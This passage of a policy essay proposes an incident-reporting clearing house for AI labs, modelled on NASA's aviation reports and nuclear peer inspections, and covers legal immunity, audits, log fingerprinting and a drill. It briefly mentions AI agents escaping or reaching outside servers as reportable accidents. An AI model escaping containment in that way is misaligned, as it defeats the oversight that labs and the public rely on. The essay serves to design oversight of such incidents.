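At first NASA received about 400 reports a month. It averaged 8,841 a month in 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000. AOPA notes that about 42 percent of reports don't involve breaking rules, so many people report without needing the immunity.

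An AI clearing house could likewise remove names, destroy originals and have no power to punish. The immunity is harder to copy. It excludes accidents, so it suits near misses better than an attack with a victim, and it does not stop injured people from suing. The five-year condition would not work for a company that runs thousands of agents, because the company would use up its immunity almost at once. A better condition would be that the lab had not ignored an earlier notice about the same flaw.

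In aviation, individual pilots, controllers and mechanics can report a hazard without their employer's approval. A notice from a lab would normally need approval from executives and lawyers, so the clearing house should also accept reports directly from engineers.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them.

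The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how INPO's inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO shared useful lessons with the other plants after removing the name of the site.

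Each year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others there. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged the best plants less. Its board would have considered ending the coverage of any utility that left INPO, and none had ever left.

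Even so, INPO took years to establish its authority, and needed a regulator's help to do it. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Letters and extra inspections did not solve the problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually shut the plant down, and INPO's criticism of the recovery plan contributed to several executives losing their jobs in 1988.

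INPO probably made plants safer, though better regulation also helped. NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Newcomers are less convinced, and by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some young AI labs would probably also be reluctant to join a similar body.

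Unlike AI labs, most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility that admitted a problem did not lose customers to the others. A catastrophe at one AI lab might bring strict laws for all of them, but a modest accident may just send that lab's customers to a competitor. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting systems may work better for risks that the reporters share an interest in solving, or with incentives such as safe harbors, which protect companies from penalties within stated limits. The labs' shared interest may therefore be enough to get them to report the worst dangers, but they will need those incentives to report routine accidents.

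Inspection is also expensive. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, nearly $1 million for each reactor. The $8 million a year proposed in 2024 for an AI clearing house would pay for passing on warnings but not for inspecting the developers that send them.

### Lawsuits, publicity and limited immunity

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A clearing house that removes a lab's name from a notice therefore protects the lab from rivals but not from a plaintiff, who can demand the lab's own copy.

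Companies respond to this risk by writing less down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how this has already happened in insurance against cyberattacks, where companies and their insurers bury the results of investigations because those results could become evidence of negligence. The same could happen under SAFE because, as the software vendor TinyFish points out, a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the detailed records that SAFE would have companies keep.

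Congress could protect the notice from court demands without protecting the facts behind it. A 2005 law does this for American hospitals. Courts generally can't demand the safety reports that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organizations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar law for AI could cover the notice, the clearing house's analysis and the minutes of the yearly review. Anyone the agent had harmed could still obtain its logs.

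Penalties from regulators are a separate problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes conditional protection, which can reduce or waive the penalty if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The protection can exclude serious and bad-faith cases. This is better than blanket immunity, which would weaken a lab's reason to prevent accidents. A notice should never reduce what the lab owes its victims.

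In the game, protection that cut what a developer loses by reporting from 3 to 1 would lower the required D from 0.90 to 0.69, even if rivals still detected only one in ten failures to report.

Besides its antitrust exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 preserves attorney-client privilege and confidentiality for the threat information it covers. A stopgap keeps these protections in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035.

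A lab may also worry that whatever it tells the government will become public. In 1984 a campaign group requested safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. The D.C. Circuit decided the matter in INPO's favor, by seven votes to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government stays confidential if its owner would not normally publish it. The ruling helps protect reports from requests by journalists and competitors, but it doesn't prevent discovery in a lawsuit.

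Bad publicity can hurt a company that reports honestly, even if nobody sues it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The parties should promise not to use each other's notices in advertising, sales meetings or briefings to reporters. The clearing house could publish yearly totals for the whole group, so that the public learns how common accidents are without seeing companies ranked by how many they admitted to.

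### Finding out what a lab kept quiet

Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden accident. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it doesn't list a clearing house run by an industry group. So the labs should promise in the agreement that staff may report to the clearing house, and that they will not enforce secrecy contracts against anyone who does. If only six people saw an accident, removing a name from the report will not hide who sent it, so the clearing house could use the report to direct an audit instead of passing it on.

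An auditor who examines a random fifth of a lab's agent test runs has about a 20 percent chance of finding any one unreported accident, provided the records show it. That chance alone would lower the required D in the game from 0.90 to 0.81.

The auditor needs more than a summary of what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that public reports leave out useful but sensitive records, such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The auditor should read these records at the lab and take away only a finding.

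Labs could also make it harder to rewrite records later. Each day a lab would compute a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and send it to the clearing house. The clearing house could not learn the logs' contents from the code. Months later, an auditor could recompute the code and compare it with the original to see whether the logs have changed. This would not catch a lab that never recorded an accident.

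INPO's use of inspectors from other utilities would be hard to copy, because a rival's engineer who reads the logs of a lab's agent may learn how that lab trains it. The oil industry's regulator raised a similar worry about oil companies inspecting one another. Auditors who work for none of the labs would be safer. Their contracts should run for several years, so that a lab can't dismiss an auditor for finding a problem.

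Governments can go further than any auditor a lab hires. Ortega proposes letting an agency investigate the cause of an incident by testing the model extensively and examining some of its inner workings. The agency could then require every affected developer to fix the same weakness. It would need enough experts to use that power.

An easier check is to compare what a lab tells governments with what it tells its rivals. Each lab could give the clearing house a dated list of the incident reports it has filed with any government. If a lab has told European officials about an escaped agent but sent its rivals nothing, the clearing house will see the omission.

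These methods work best together. If staff, auditors, governments and victims each had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing a hidden accident, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one of them exposed it, and the required D would fall to 0.71. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a lab that hides an accident from its auditor will usually hide it from the government too.

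Most of these checks are unavailable between Washington and Beijing. Neither government is likely to let the other's auditors into its labs, so each would have to rely on victims, leaks and its own intelligence services. The two governments are therefore most likely to report honestly on events that the other side can already partly see, such as AI agents attacking computers across the border. Neither should assume that no incident has happened just because the other hasn't reported one.

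### False alarms, flooding and probing

A lab could try to delay a rival's product launch by sending a frightening notice just before it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the public page for the aviation system, says the agency does not verify the reports. That is acceptable when a report only prompts an airport to inspect a sign, but acting on a false AI warning could cost a lab days of sales. The clearing house should label a first notice "unverified", recommend only steps that are easy to reverse, and try to reproduce the failure before advising anything more costly. It knows who sent each notice, so it can expel a lab that invents one, but it should not penalize honest mistakes.

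A lab could also hide one embarrassing accident among a hundred trivial ones and later point out that it had reported everything. The remedy is to sort notices before passing them on. In February 2026, for example, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Labs should also have to rank their own notices by severity, so that an auditor can check whether they ranked a serious one too low.

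Probing is harder to spot. A lab might describe a flaw in a training method it suspects a rival of using, then see whether the rival asks for the fix. Recipients should therefore be able to download every test and fix without telling the sender. The clearing house can also refuse to pass on follow-up questions that would not help anyone repair a system.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of notices depends on how many accidents happen and what share of them the labs report, so notices can rise while accidents fall. Suppose the labs have 40 accidents in the first year and report a quarter of them, which makes 10 notices. If they have 30 accidents in the second year and report 60 percent, they send 18 notices, an increase of 80 percent even though accidents fell by a quarter.

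Aviation shows that many reports and good safety can go together. Switzerland's civil aviation office, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025, and the country's commercial aviation had no fatal accidents that year. But more reports can also mean more failures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that AI incidents in an OECD database increased by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025. The total alone can't show whether AI systems failed more often or people noticed more of their failures.

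Audits can help separate the two. If auditors independently find 10 accidents in the second year and the labs had already reported 6 of them, the reporting rate is about 60 percent. Dividing the 18 notices by 0.6 gives an estimate of 30 accidents. The estimate is probably too low, because accidents that are easy for an auditor to find are also harder for a lab to hide.

| Measure | Good sign | How it can mislead |
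|---|---|---|
| Share of independently discovered accidents that the lab had already reported | Rising | Auditors miss the best-hidden accidents |
| Time from discovery to first notice | Falling | Labs may record the discovery late |
| Near misses reported for each serious accident | Rising | Labs may pad the total with trivial cases |
| Notices that led another lab to fix something | Rising | Labs may not admit that they had the flaw |
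| Repeats of a failure after a notice about it | Falling | A repeat may go unreported |

Auditors should look especially closely at a lab that reports nothing, though it may have better safeguards. If similar labs average six notices a year, and accidents occur independently, an equally honest lab with the same accident rate would have nothing to report in about one year out of 400.

Nobody will be able to measure how many disasters the agreement prevented. NASA concedes the same about its own reporting system after 50 years and 2.3 million reports. But NASA can point to specific changes. The rule banning unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight, for example, drew heavily on pilots' reports.

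### The yearly review and the drill

The review could take two days. On the first, safety staff would go through the year's most instructive accidents and ask which notices arrived late, which ones nobody could use, and whether the list of reportable events needs changing. The auditors would present their estimate of how many accidents went unreported. Each lab would say what it had done about the previous year's recommendations.

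On the second day, the chief executives would meet privately, as the nuclear executives do, and see every lab's grade. The grade should measure how promptly and completely a lab reports accidents, not how many it had. If it counted accidents, the easiest way to get a better grade would be to hide some. The executive whose lab had the worst grade would explain it to the others.

The drill should take place a few months before the review, so that the results can be discussed there. Two senior managers at one lab would agree to the drill in advance, and the lab's other staff would not know about it.

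| Step | What happens | What the clearing house checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It plants signs in the lab's monitoring system that an agent has reached an outside server | How long the staff take to notice |
| 2 | The staff call the server's owner, played by a clearing-house employee | Whether they find the right number and call at once |
| 3 | The lab sends its first notice | Whether it meets the deadline and leaves out secrets |
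| 4 | The clearing house marks the notice "exercise" and forwards it | Whether every lab confirms receipt, including at night |
| 5 | The other labs describe what they would do | Whether the notice told them enough to act |

The label in the fourth step keeps other labs from shutting down real products. The organizers should also warn the police and relevant regulators beforehand, in case someone at the first lab calls them.

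A drill tests the people who watch the agents and write the notices, but it can't show whether executives will approve a notice about a real accident that nobody outside the company has seen. Auditors should therefore look most closely at the weeks before a major release, when an executive has the most to gain from keeping quiet.
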